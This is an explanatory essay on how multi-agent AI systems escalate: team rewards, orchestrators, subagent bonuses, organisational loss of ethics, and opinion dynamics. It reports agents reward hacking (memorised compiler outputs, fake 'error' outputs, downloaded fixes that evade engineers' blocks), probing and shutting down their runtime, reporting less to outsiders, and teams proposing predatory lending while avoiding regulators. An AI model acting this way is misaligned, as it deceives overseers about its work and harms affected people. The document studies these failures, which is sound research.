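OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, started from partly individual rewards. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes of a team. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting called team spirit, written τ, that mixed each hero's own reward ρᵢ with the team's average ρ̄:

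rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, so that the average is 2.

| Team spirit τ | Hero who earned the points | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Berner and colleagues wanted heroes to act for the whole team, which corresponds to τ = 1. They started τ at 0.3, because a hero that is still learning to fight gets a clearer signal from its own results, and later raised it to 1. A second training run reached the same skill with τ never above 0.8, so complete sharing was not essential.

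When τ, the weight on the team's average reward, is below 1, the heroes' goals differ slightly, and a hero may gain by taking gold that would be more useful to a teammate. Raising τ to 1 removes that conflict but doesn't fix flaws in the reward itself, because the five rewards add up to the same total whatever τ is. If the individual rewards give too much reward for some action, sharing them spreads the excess across the team.

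The designers had to correct such excessive rewards by hand. They rewarded gold, experience, health and destroyed buildings as well as winning, because wins alone are too rare to learn from quickly. Killing an enemy hero brought so much gold and experience that they subtracted 0.6 from the reward for each kill.

In a smaller experiment, they removed all these extra rewards and rewarded only winning. The agents still learned to consistently beat a program with hand-written rules, but needed far more games. Designers can sometimes avoid a proxy by training agents on more games, if they can measure what they really want as easily as a win in Dota 2.

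### Teams of language models

Until recently, engineers mostly trained language models one at a time and combined them afterwards. Some have trained an orchestrator while leaving its subagents unchanged, partly because it is unclear which agent deserves credit for a team's result. Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning instead trained whole teams on one shared reward.

In each team, a "CEO" agent receives a task, writes a plan and hires up to eight specialists. The agents share files and a message board, and all run on the same 120-billion-parameter model. The training program runs 16 attempts at a task and compares their total rewards. It doesn't estimate how much each agent contributed, so if an attempt did better than the others, everything its agents wrote becomes more likely. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

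The designers intended teams to use more agents. A time limit made parallel work worthwhile, and the designers also penalised teams that hired fewer agents than allowed. But the teams also changed in ways that nobody had specified. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%, and the share in which an agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

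The same training also produced a lot of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task. Zarov and colleagues audited the training records every one to three days and made 305 corrections to 114 collections of tasks. In 60 of the collections, the environment had revealed some form of the correct answers, for instance in error messages, while other cases took more effort from the agents.

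| Task | What agents did | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a C compiler | Stored the outputs of an existing compiler in a table | 1,247 | 289 for the best honest attempt |
| Write a graphics driver | Reported that every program failed to compile | 0.71–0.76, about four-fifths of it from this trick | 0.37 for the best honest attempt |
| Write a WebAssembly interpreter | Printed "error" for every input | 28.74 | About 38 for the best honest attempt |
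| Fix bugs in existing software | Downloaded the real fix from GitHub | 0.58 on average | 0.05 on average for other attempts |

When the engineers blocked one way of getting the answers, the agents often found another. After the engineers removed the answers from the project's history, agents downloaded fixes from GitHub, which happened in 24 of 66 attempts in one audit. In the compiler task, the engineers had renamed variables and changed the spacing in the test programs to stop stored answers from matching. One agent ignored names and spacing when it looked up an answer, and its table of stored answers matched all 518 altered programs.

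Some agents went beyond the task and probed the system that ran it. Zarov and colleagues observed this in 25 collections of tasks, and in one hacking exercise it happened in 23 of 146 attempts. For example, some agents tried to shut down the program that carried out their commands, and others moved system files. This is escalation in scope, although it ended the agents' own sessions and the audit found no case of an agent obtaining a password or other credentials.

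These figures measure hacking by teams, but they don't show that working in a team caused it. A single agent built the compiler's table of answers, and an agent working alone could have printed "error" or visited GitHub. The audit counts cases without separating teams from single agents. About a fifth of the training attempts used one agent, so a direct comparison should be possible.

There are reasons to expect team training to make reward hacking worse. A team of nine agents is more likely than a lone agent to discover a shortcut, and the shared reward then goes to all nine. Because they all run on one model, rewarding a shortcut that one agent discovers makes every copy more likely to use it. On the other hand, a team uses more computing power per attempt, and the reward also reinforces whatever honest work the other eight were doing, so training reinforces the shortcut less precisely.

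An exploit can spread among agents without a shared reward. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents individually until they learned to cheat automatic tests. Other agents without that training then copied the trick from the trained agents' code.

Learning to cheat in training may also affect behaviour elsewhere. Zarov and colleagues cite 2025 research in which models that had learned reward hacks in coding tasks later misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. Their own tests of the team-trained model gave mixed results. When groups could spend tokens against a rival team, the share they spent that way fell from 56% early in training to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. In a fishing game, the agents stayed close to the sustainable catch throughout. These results count against the idea that training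 on a collective reward simply makes agents more aggressive.

The training also did not reliably make the agents better at cooperating. In a stag hunt, each agent chooses between a safe payoff and a larger one that it gets only if the others also take the risk. The share choosing the risky option fell from 98% to 56% during training, while more agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff in their reasoning. Learners in the climbing game drift towards the safe choice in a similar way, but this group had started out coordinating almost perfectly.

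In simulated scenarios, the agents almost always refused to do harm themselves. None joined a cyberattack or took control away from humans, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a falsified safety report refused. The most worrying change for human oversight was that, as training went on, agents in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios became less likely to tell people outside the team what was happening. In the safety-report scenario, reporting to outsiders dipped and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it. Their experiments do not isolate that cause, and they plan to test it by adding a reward for reporting to outsiders.

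## What changes when one controller directs many agents

The teams that Zarov and colleagues trained each had a "CEO" agent, which decided how many specialists to hire and what each should work on. A hospital could similarly put its robots under a dispatcher. Central direction should prevent the corridor jam and several other kinds of escalation. For example, agents that know they share a dispatcher have less reason to mistake one another for saboteurs. But the whole team then depends on what one program observes, how it words its orders and what it counts as success.

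### The controller's loop

A controller repeatedly observes the situation, divides the goal into parts, assigns the parts to agents, collects their reports and reassigns the agents. Any of these steps can make the group do more than its designers wanted.

Suppose the parcel scanner on ward 6 breaks. The dispatcher sees no deliveries recorded there, so it sends more robots. The scanner still records nothing, so the dispatcher keeps sending more until robots fill the ward. Each robot's camera shows a pile of parcels by the door, but the robots don't choose where to go.

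Limits can disappear when the controller divides the goal. Suppose a hospital manager tells the dispatcher that controls the delivery robots to empty the depot by noon and keep the fire exits clear. The dispatcher then tells robot 17 to take 12 parcels to ward 6 by noon, leaving out the limit because it applied to the whole job and isn't obviously part of any one robot's share. Robot 17 can now park in front of a fire exit without disobeying any order it received. Even if the dispatcher has only a 5% chance of leaving the limit out of each order, when it sends one order to each of 20 robots, there is a 64% chance that at least one robot never receives the limit.

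When one controller assigns the work, a mistaken order can reach every agent at once, and the total error then grows in proportion to the number of agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes experiments that planted a known error in the instructions of a team's entry-point agent and tracked how many other agents adopted it. In teams arranged as a chain, the error spread from one agent to the next. Someone watching a chain has a chance to intervene between two agents, but not when an orchestrator sends the same briefing to 100 subagents at once. The subagents are also unlikely to question the briefing, since their job is to follow it, and training as a subagent may strengthen that deference.

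Agents' reports to the controller are short, so they leave things out. Robot 17 reports 12 parcels delivered and doesn't mention the fire exit. In the dispatcher's records, robot 17 looks fast, so the dispatcher gives it more work and may send other robots by the same route.

Reassigning unfinished work creates a feedback loop that can grow out of control. Suppose an orchestrator needs ten results, each subagent takes three rounds to produce one, and in every round the orchestrator launches a new subagent for each missing result. It will launch 30 subagents before the first result arrives. The beer-game players made the same mistake when they ordered more beer without counting what was already in transit. The number of subagents grows even faster if they can launch subagents of their own. If the orchestrator launches five, each of those launches five, and each of these launches five more,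 the team has 155 subagents.

### Cars that stop to raise the average speed

A controller can also carry out its plan exactly and still do harm, because its reward measures the wrong thing. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a single policy to control self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In one test, cars from a ramp had to merge onto a busy highway. The policy received the position and speed of each car it controlled and of the cars just ahead and behind, and it set each controlled car's acceleration. The designers wanted short journeys, but in this version they rewarded high average speed.

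Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the highway traffic. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, so the average speed rose, but the stopped cars made the average journey take much longer.

For example, suppose 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp, all with one kilometre to go. If the two merge, everyone drives at 72 kilometres an hour and arrives in 50 seconds. If the controller holds the two back for ten minutes, the other 18 drive at 90 kilometres an hour and arrive in 40 seconds. While the 18 are driving, the average speed of all 20 cars is 81 kilometres an hour, up from 72, even counting the two waiting cars as zero. But the average journey takes at least 96 seconds instead of 50. At these speeds, holding cars back raises the average speed as long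 as fewer than four of the 20 are waiting.

A controller rewarded for average speed can stop some of its cars completely so that the rest go faster, whereas a driver who wants to get home would not sit on a ramp for ten minutes to help strangers. The escalation here was in intensity, from slowing down a little to stopping.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards across four simulations, which also covered epidemic policy, insulin doses and a video game. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, more capable policies did worse by the designers' true goal. In four of those five, including the merging cars, the policy suddenly switched strategies above a certain network size, and the proxy reward jumped while the true reward dropped. Engineers who tested only the smaller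 networks would have seen cars merging sensibly, with no gradual decline to warn them.

Average speed, the proxy used in the merging test, was the only proxy that correlated negatively with the true goal. In most of the other cases, policies exploited the reward even though the correlation was strongly positive. A proxy that tracks the goal well on ordinary behaviour can therefore fail once a policy is capable enough to find unusual behaviour.

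Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small policy that people had checked. For the merging cars with the speed reward, their three detectors ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment used small networks in simulators, whereas a language-model orchestrator gets most of its goals in words. It is still a clear early demonstration that a controller design that is harmless at one size can be harmful at the next.

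### Launching too many subagents

Anthropic's research system was not rewarded in training for launching subagents, yet early versions started 50 of them for simple queries. In its June 2025 account, Anthropic attributes some of the waste to how the lead agent divided the work. At first, the lead agent gave vague instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and several subagents ran the same searches. Vague instructions can also lead to more subagents, because if five subagents all search for the same thing, parts of the question remain unanswered and the lead agent has a reason to launch more.

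Anthropic's engineers set effort limits, which still allowed more than ten subagents for complex research. They also watched simulated agents work step by step, then told the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear boundaries.

The lead agent waited for each batch to finish before counting the missing results, so it didn't count work still in progress as missing and could avoid launching 30 subagents for ten results. However, a model may misjudge or ignore a limit written in its prompt. A cap in the software that starts the subagents would apply whatever the lead agent decided, but it would also prevent the lead agent from launching 50 subagents for the rare task that needs them.

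The cost of excess agents can grow faster than their number. Across team structures, Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of reasoning turns T for a team of n agents with the formula

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 51 turns for five agents and 157 for ten, so doubling the team roughly triples the number of turns. The figure for ten is an extrapolation, and the number of turns should grow more slowly with team size when subagents never talk to one another than when everybody does.

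### Rewarding an orchestrator for parallel work

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, went further than prompting and trained its model to decide when to launch subagents. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a method called parallel-agent reinforcement learning. Training updates only the orchestrator, and the subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. This avoids much of the credit assignment problem, which is that a right or wrong final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did. The orchestrator's training treats the subagents' output as part of the environment, like search results.

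Without help, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, a habit that Moonshot calls serial collapse. The designers therefore added a bonus for launching subagents. That created the opposite problem, which they call spurious parallelism: the orchestrator could collect the bonus by launching many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way. To prevent this, they added another bonus for subtasks that subagents actually completed. The full reward was

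r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

Here r_parallel rewards launching subagents, r_finish rewards the rate at which they finish their subtasks, and r_perf rewards the quality of the final answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ scale the first two rewards, and training gradually reduced both weights to zero.

An example with invented numbers shows why all of this was necessary. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, each subagent launch earns 0.02, and a finish bonus of 0.5 is added if every subagent completes its subtask.

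| What the orchestrator does | Launch bonus only | Both bonuses | No bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 5 useful subagents | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, 60 subagents that finish nothing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, 60 subagents that finish trivial subtasks | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0 |

If the only bonus is for launching subagents, the orchestrator earns more reward by launching 60 idle ones than by giving the right answer. Adding a bonus for finished subtasks fixes this, but then rewards the orchestrator for handing out 60 trivial subtasks. The right answer reliably earns more only once the bonuses are removed, and by then the orchestrator has learned how to use subagents. Smaller bonus weights might have prevented the loophole, but designers can't be sure of the right weights in advance.

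Moonshot also limited the time the system could take. It counted critical steps, which are the steps on the longest path through the work:

critical steps = Σₜ [ S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) ]

At stage t, the orchestrator takes S_main(t) steps, usually one, and subagent i takes S_sub,i(t) steps. The number of critical steps in a stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If a search takes one agent 30 steps, splitting it evenly among three subagents reduces it to 11 critical steps, ten for the subagents working in parallel and one for the orchestrator.

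This measure rewards dividing the work evenly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, says it penalises false parallelism, but that overstates what the formula does. If the orchestrator launches 97 more subagents that repeat the same ten-step searches, the total steps rise from 31 to 1,001 but the count stays at 11, so the extra subagents neither improve nor worsen the score. A designer who wants to limit participation also has to count total steps or subagents.

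The method produced a swarm that completed broad searches up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The survey reports that a swarm can have up to 100 subagents and take 1,500 coordinated steps. It also notes that Moonshot hasn't published enough for others to reproduce the full training, so outsiders cannot easily check how much spurious parallelism remained.

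Fixed subagents also have a drawback, because the orchestrator can learn how they behave while they learn nothing about it. If subagents refuse a harmful task when given all of it but accept it in pieces, and the task's score doesn't penalise the harm, training will favour an orchestrator that splits the task up. Nothing in the Kimi K2.5 results suggests that this happened, but dividing up work has led teams of language models to drop ethical limits even without such training.

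### AI organisations that are less ethical than their members

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, who are mostly Anthropic researchers. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to "AI organisations", which are teams of agents that have different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

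Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy. Shen and colleagues based each on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency. Clients asked, for example, how to earn more from loans, downsize a company or sell painkillers. The consultancy had managers, specialists and interns, who exchanged emails until a communication director wrote the final proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent the same list of roles and had it simulate a discussion among them before writing its own proposal.

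The other two tasks went to a software team, whose project manager split the work into tickets for programmers. The first was to build a news recommender that picks the 50 articles likely to get the most views. In the data, false articles got more views on average. The second was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and a quarter of the patients had sepsis.

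For the consultancy, a language model graded each proposal on business value and, separately, on ethics. The ethics grader used eight criteria, including dignity, discrimination and cruelty, adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues instead ran the finished programs and measured the views, the share of false articles, the cost per patient and the share of sepsis cases missed. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

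With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents, on average over the 12 tasks. The loan task shows how large the difference could be. Shen and colleagues report that a single agent refused to target the bank's most profitable customers, because that would be predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. It scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The organisation proposed finding customers in poor neighbourhoods and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and added a plan to minimise regulators' attention. It scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

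Refusals explain about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and organisations. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. On the grader's original scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher with refusals included and 2.27 points higher after Shen and colleagues removed them. The 2.27-point gap is 1.59 times the typical spread of scores within a group (a measure called Cohen's d). If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen proposal from a single agent would be more ethical than one from an organisation about 87% of the time.

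An automatic grader may favour cautious wording. To check for this, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. The raters did not know which proposals came from organisations.

| Average ethics score, 74 proposals | Single agents | Organisations | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Automatic grader | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.74 |

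Human raters found the same gap, but it was half as large relative to the spread of their ratings. Their scores agreed only moderately with the grader's (rank correlation 0.57). The direction of the result is therefore better established than its size. The raters were crowdworkers, so their judgements reflect ordinary opinion rather than expertise in ethics or law.

### How the limits got lost

The transcripts suggest that ethical limits were lost when managers divided the work. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those with narrow roles, such as projecting revenue or searching the web, did their tasks without considering whether the plan was acceptable. An agent working alone was given the whole problem and always discussed the ethics. In the software team, no agent kept track of the ethical goal for the system as a whole.

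Single agents wrote news recommender programs that combined a language model with fixed rules against false articles, such as filters for headlines in capitals, in 30 of 50 attempts. Teams wrote programs that used a language model alone in 37 of 50 attempts, almost always without safeguards.

Agents that noticed a problem had little effect. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from the agents that had raised no objection. In the software team, one programmer devised a method that maximised false articles and asked another for approval. The second had written a more balanced method but approved the request anyway. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own.

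These examples fit the explanation, but Shen and colleagues picked them out after the fact. The experiment did not vary how narrowly managers divided the tasks while keeping everything else the same. It also compared organisations to a single agent that had the whole task, not to the independent baseline, so it can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of contact between agents.

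Central direction does not seem to be the cause. Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy or a central hub and others flat or random. Structure made little difference, though hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered more. Flat organisations also divide the work, so they can lose a limit in the same way.

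The choice of model mattered a great deal. The table shows how far organisations scored above or below single agents for each of two versions of Claude Opus.

| Organisation's score minus single agent's | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, business | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Consultancy, ethics | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender, business | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| News recommender, ethics | −0.142 | −0.142 |
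| Sepsis treatment, business | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| Sepsis treatment, ethics | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and organisations nearly closed on the consultancy and sepsis tasks. On the news recommender task, the gap did not change, because both became more ethical by the same amount. Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1. OpenAI's models showed no clear gap, but this is not very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format.

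Anthropic has released several newer models since Opus 4.5, and the trend from one Opus model to the next gives some reason to expect smaller gaps between teams and single agents. The news recommender task is a reason not to assume this, because better behaviour by a single agent can carry over fully to a team on one task without reducing the team's disadvantage on another.

### Evidence that an orchestrator contains errors

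Other experiments suggest that a controller makes a team safer. When Kim and colleagues compared team structures, they also included two in which peers talk to one another.

| Structure | Growth of errors | Tasks solved | Reasoning turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Peers that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |
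| Orchestrator, with messages between subagents | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the orchestrator's lower figure to its cross-checking. Independent agents left out information they needed, such as a fact established earlier, at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for agents with an orchestrator. Central direction restored missing information here, whereas it coincided with losing information in the result for AI organisations.

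The orchestrator could also lower a team's performance by dividing a task that had no natural parts. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, teams with an orchestrator scored 50.3% lower than single agents. To craft a wall, the orchestrator would assign one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft, although only the crafting was necessary. Teams with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where separate agents could study company filings, news and operations.

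*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple theory of when a central hub helps. Suppose n agents each make an error on their own subtask with probability p, the hub catches each error with probability d, and the team fails if any error gets through. The team then fails more often than a single agent with one subtask by a factor of

A = [1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ] / p

With ten agents and an error rate of 2%, the factor is 9.1 if the hub catches nothing, which is no better than having no hub, and 2.4 if it catches three-quarters of the errors. The hub's benefit depends on d, its ability to notice a particular kind of error, and putting an agent in the middle doesn't guarantee that ability.

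The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 do not give a reliable value for d. Their ratio would correspond to an orchestrator that catches about 74% of errors, but by this theory A can never exceed n, and none of the teams had as many as 17 agents. The figure of 17.2 measures extra work, not failures. In Kim and colleagues' own statistical model, the growth of errors also did not significantly predict team performance once other measures, such as efficiency, were included. The tasks solved are more solid evidence. By that measure, an orchestrator was clearly better than isolated agents and about as good as one agent working alone.

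### A chief executive in name only

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, appointing a leader changed very little. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm had a forum and a shared code repository. Some swarms were told only to form teams and work together. Others were also given a list of teams to form, such as programmers, artists and testers. In a third version, Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

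All three kinds of swarm produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow. The model mattered more than the prompt. With 80 agents, swarms of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files.

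An experiment by the journalist Evan Ratliff suggests that a title alone does not give one agent control over others. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes how he set up a company run by AI agents and named one of them, Kyle, chief executive. The title appeared only in Kyle's written instructions, and the software gave him no control over the other agents. When Ratliff asked the agents about their weekend and then logged off, they kept planning a hiking trip until they had used up $30 of credit. A controller with the power to end the conversation could have stopped them, as could a limit on turns, which Ratliff introduced afterwards.

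James Zou of Stanford University, by contrast, put one agent in charge of coordinating a team's work and had another look for mistakes. The team designed proteins against variants of the COVID-19 virus, and two of the proteins showed promise in simple laboratory tests. This is a single success without a comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the hierarchy contributed.

### What would reconcile the results

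The results conflict less than they appear to because the experiments looked at different kinds of error. Kim and colleagues counted mistakes that make a task fail, such as a wrong sum or a forgotten fact. An orchestrator tasked with getting the right answer has reason to look for these. Shen and colleagues studied choices that raise the business score, such as lending to people who can't afford to repay. A manager that judges reports by their business value has no reason to send such a proposal back. In the formula, the same orchestrator can therefore have a d of 0.75 for arithmetic errors and close to zero for ethical ones.

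A controller also needs the power to act on what it finds. An orchestrator that combines all the results can leave one out, but a chief executive with only a title can only make requests, which the other agents can ignore. The game-building swarms are therefore evidence that a title alone does not prevent escalation, but they are weak evidence about whether an orchestrator that can reject work or stop an agent would prevent it.

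Two findings complicate this explanation. Shen and colleagues found that adding simple forms of review did not close the gap, so assigning an agent to check the work isn't sufficient. That agent may approve whatever passes the existing tests, as the programmers did. Opus 4.5 also nearly eliminated the combined gap across 11 of the 12 tasks without any change in structure. Perhaps its agents considered the ethics even when their narrow instructions left them out, in which case good subagents can compensate for what a manager omits.

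A direct test would give the consultancy tasks to teams of equal size with equal computing budgets. Some orchestrators could reject work, while others would have the title but not that power. Half of each group would copy the ethical limits into every subtask and check the results against them. The same agents working without contact would be the independent baseline. If the explanation is right, orchestrators that can reject work but don't check ethical limits should produce proposals with fewer arithmetic errors but at least as many predatory loans.

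## How language-model agents push one another towards extremes

An orchestrator influences its subagents by giving them orders. Agents without that authority also influence one another, through the opinions they state and the choices that others can see. This influence does not always make a team more moderate. When agents simply average their opinions, the cautious ones dilute the views of a reckless one, but language models often respond to one another in other ways.

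### What averaging can and cannot do

The American statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of averaging in 1974. Each agent's opinion is a number. In every round, the agent replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, its own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

The weight wᵢⱼ is how much agent i trusts agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

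Suppose three agents at the hospital have to agree how fast robots may drive past the wards. A proposes 2 kilometres an hour, B proposes 4 and C proposes 9. A and B each give a weight of 0.5 to their own opinion and 0.25 to each of the others. C weights its own opinion more heavily, at 0.8, and gives 0.1 to each of the others. In the first round, A therefore moves to 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.25 kilometres an hour.

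| Round | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 7.80 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 5.26 | 5.39 | 7.14 | 5.93 |
| 3 | 5.76 | 5.79 | 6.78 | 6.11 |
| In the end | 6.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 | 6.33 |

The average rises from 5 to 6.33 because A and B trust C more than C trusts them. If C ignored them, all three would end at 9. But no agent can go above 9 or below 2, because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers that go into it. If the team settles on 12 kilometres an hour, something other than averaging must have happened.

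### Group polarisation

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that discussion can make human groups more extreme. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked people to advise characters who faced a risky choice, such as whether to leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. Each person named the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risk. After discussion, groups settled on lower chances than the average their members had named beforehand.

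Later studies found that some groups became more cautious, so the effect wasn't specific to risk. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French school students with a favourable opinion of President de Gaulle thought even better of him after a discussion, while their unfavourable opinion of Americans got worse. Psychologists use the term group polarisation when discussion moves a group's average further in the direction it already leaned. DeGroot's model could produce such a shift only if members with extreme views had more influence than the rest.

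Polarisation can mean that a whole group moves towards one extreme or that it splits into opposing camps, and some measures do not distinguish between them. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) scores a group of language-model agents by their average distance from neutral, which rises just as much if half the group moves to each end of the scale as it does if everyone moves to the same end.

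One explanation for group polarisation is that people hear a one-sided set of arguments. For example, three agents might be deciding whether to skip a safety test. Each knows two reasons for skipping it that the others don't know, and all three know the same one reason against. If an agent's opinion is the number of reasons for minus the number against, all three start at +1. Averaging their opinions would leave them there, but if they share all their reasons, each knows six for and one against, and they all move to +5.

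None of these agents reasoned badly. If skipping the test is a good idea, the discussion has improved their judgement. Copies of one model with identical prompts should be less prone to this effect, since they start with much the same arguments. The effect is more likely when an orchestrator gives each subagent different files to read.

Comparison with peers is another explanation. People often like to go slightly further than those around them in the direction their group approves of. If each agent aims for half a point above the group's current average, the average rises by half a point every round until something stops it. A language model may not care about its reputation, but an instruction to be more thorough than the other reviewers would have much the same effect.

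### Do language models polarise?

So far there is little evidence that discussion alone reliably pushes groups of language models towards extremes. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) simulated group polarisation with language-model agents and tested possible causes by adding single sentences to the agents' instructions. They found that an added sentence can make agents discuss more without making the group's opinion more extreme.

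Convergence seems to be the more common result. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), all groups that started from neutral opinions converged. No group split into camps, even when each agent attended only to the peer it found most compelling.

The same paper tested groups of ten agents whose instructions gave them firm views, with and without discussion. Discussion led some Claude Opus 5 agents to abandon their assigned positions. They moved by a median of 0.53 on the opinion scale and a fifth changed sides, whereas without contact they moved by 0.22 and none changed sides. Agents running GPT-4.1, an older model, moved less with discussion (0.19) than without it (0.28).

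### Majorities that grow

Agents that choose between two options can't settle on a position in between, so complete agreement is the most extreme outcome possible. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied such choices with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw which opinion every other agent supported and then stated its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

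Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. It runs from −1 to 1. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent picked the first opinion fitted a single formula:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning towards the first opinion.

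If agents with no leaning each copied a random peer, a 60–40 split would tend to stay 60–40, which is a gain of 1. Under the formula, the gain for a small majority is β. When β = 2, agents with no leaning who face a 60–40 split each join the majority 69% of the time, and the majority then tends to grow until about 98% of the group agrees.

Following the majority can also trap a group in an opinion its members don't favour. If β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent facing an even split picks the first opinion 60% of the time. But if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, more than 96% of the group will still hold it later. By the same formula, a large group reliably switches to the first opinion only if its members would pick it at least 74% of the time when facing an even split.

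De Marzo and colleagues found traps of this kind in practice. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the range where a group can get stuck, compared with 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. In one experiment, they added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 Gemma agents. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 were removed. On another pair, renewable energy versus fossil fuels, Gemma agents always returned to renewable energy because their own leaning towards it was strong enough.

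The paper calls a trapped group misaligned, but only in the sense that it holds an opinion the same agents would have rejected if they had started evenly split. Neither opinion has to be the one designers want. The results show that a temporary disturbance can have a lasting effect on agents that remember nothing, but not how often a working team would get stuck, because the experimenters imposed the lopsided starts.

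### Cascades

The first few agents to act in a team can make the same choice by chance. Economists showed in the early 1990s how this can mislead even perfectly rational agents. Suppose agents decide one after another whether a shortcut is safe. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each can see earlier agents' choices but not their evidence. If the first two make the same choice, the third should follow them even if its own evidence disagrees, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later agent is in the same position, so their private evidence no longer affects the outcome.

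The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two agents start over. The cascade is therefore wrong in about 16% of cases (0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49)), however many agents join it. If 101 agents voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes.

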